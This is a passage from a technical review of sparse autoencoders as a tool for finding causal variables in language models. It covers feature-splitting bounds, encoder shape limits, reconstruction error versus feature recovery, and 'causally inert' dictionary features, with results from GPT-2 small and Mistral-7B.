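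They prove a general version of this. Suppose a variable occupies $d$ dimensions, its hidden vectors have length $t$, and at most $k$ dictionary features can be active for it at once, with $k$ smaller than $d$. If the variable takes enough different values within its subspace, then reconstructing all of them with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ requires at least

$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

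features, where $C$ doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. For a 16-dimensional variable with eight active features, halving the permitted error doubles this lower bound. With one active feature, it multiplies the bound by $2^{15}$, or 32,768. Once 16 features can be active together, 16 perpendicular directions are enough for a perfect reconstruction.

Even then, an L1 penalty favours extra features, as it did in the two-neuron example. If a vector has equal components along 16 perpendicular directions, adding a feature in the vector's own direction cuts the penalty to a quarter. This argument doesn't apply directly to SAEs that limit the number of active features instead of penalising their values.

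Dalili and Mahdavi also measured splitting in synthetic data, using SAEs with a fixed limit on active features. They counted the dictionary features that supplied 90% of the reconstruction within a variable's subspace. For a 16-dimensional variable, the count rose from about 32 to 647 when they lowered the limit from 64 active features to 32. For a four-dimensional variable, it stayed near eight.

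This is a problem for a student with a small $K$. Replacing March with August requires the features that respond to March and those that respond to August. A selection that works for every pair of months requires the features for the whole ring.

The researchers also designed SASA, which learns groups of directions that switch on and off together. In Mistral-7B, they found 77 features that respond to month names in a standard SAE and eight such groups in SASA. In prompts that called for a month, removing the main group's subspace reduced the total probability of month names from 86.1% to 40.9%, while a random control left it at 86.1%. In GPT-2 small, SASA reconstructed the hidden vectors slightly less accurately than standard SAEs. The interventions removed a subspace or added a steering vector, so they don't show whether a SASA group could reproduce a DAS swap.

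Splitting can also affect a variable with only two values. In the 2024 comparison, the order of the names was often split across ten or more features, each of which responded to a small group of sentences with no clear meaning in common. Makelov and colleagues found similar features more often than chance would predict when they changed the random seed or the training data, so overfitting to one dataset doesn't fully explain the splitting.

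#### Variables with the wrong shape for the encoder

The encoder also limits which variables a single feature can represent. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) shows that a feature in a standard ReLU SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary and inactive on the other. If a variable's values 1, 2 and 3 lie in that order along a line, one feature can be active for 3 alone, or for 2 and 3, but not for 2 alone. DAS doesn't have this problem because it copies the position along the line and doesn't need a separate feature for each value.

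TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each input. Hindupur and colleagues show that these SAEs can separate some variables that a ReLU SAE can't, if the values differ in angle. But keeping a fixed number of features suits variables that all occupy the same number of dimensions. The researchers conclude that different SAE designs can reveal different concepts in the same network, so low recovery with one dictionary doesn't rule out success with another.

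In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues suggest that part of the hidden vector isn't suited to sparse features. They hypothesize that this part occupies few dimensions but is active on most inputs and matters to the computation. They add a small linear path beside the SAE to represent it. If a DAS subspace lay mostly in this part, a small set of sparse features would probably recover it poorly.

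An SAE may also miss a variable because another variable has a larger representation. At one attention head in GPT-2 small, the two names in the sentence affect the answer about equally. Makelov and colleagues' SAEs learned clear features for the name that appears once but few for the repeated name, whose representation is slightly smaller. When the researchers shrank the larger representation, the SAEs learned more features for the repeated name.

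Low reconstruction error doesn't rule out these failures. In synthetic data from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three SAE designs explained 67 to 73% of the variation but recovered almost none of the true features. TopK SAEs recovered nearly all of them in one dataset, but in another every design found only the most frequent features. Across 200 training runs in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), only 0.42% of the true features had a close match, although reconstruction error was near its minimum. More data may not fix this, because *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* shows that the training objective can favour merging or splitting features.

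#### Features that match but never fire

A dictionary feature can have the right direction and still be useless for a swap. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026), a small network compresses 32 known features into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal matched each of the 22 to the dictionary feature with the closest direction, ignoring sign, and calls a match *causally inert* if the dictionary feature never became active when the known feature was present.

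In a well-trained SAE, all 22 matches had a cosine of at least 0.90, but two (9%) were inert. In a poorly trained one, 17 of 22 matches (77%) were inert in the first experiment, although only one of those 17 had a cosine above 0.90. In a more controlled rerun that included only matches above 0.90, three of 18 (17%) were inert, so 17% is the fairer figure to compare with the 9%.

All the inert matches in the rerun came from pairs of known features that point in opposite directions. The SAE learned one dictionary feature for both, but its encoder can't output negative values, so the dictionary feature is active for only one of them. Suppose the base has the value 0 along this direction and the source has −1. DAS copies the −1, but the dictionary feature is 0 in both runs, so swapping it does nothing. The first of CSD's two statistics compares only directions, so it can't detect this.

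The direction still works for steering. When Bal set one inert feature to a negative value by hand, the intended output changed 310 times as much as the other outputs did on average. Successful steering along a dictionary feature therefore doesn't show that swapping its values would work.

Bal also checked a public SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts and a lower cosine threshold of 0.5. Only seven concepts had a match above the threshold, and one of those matches was inert. Seven matches are too few to estimate how common inert matches are. One dictionary feature was the closest match for eight of the 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.
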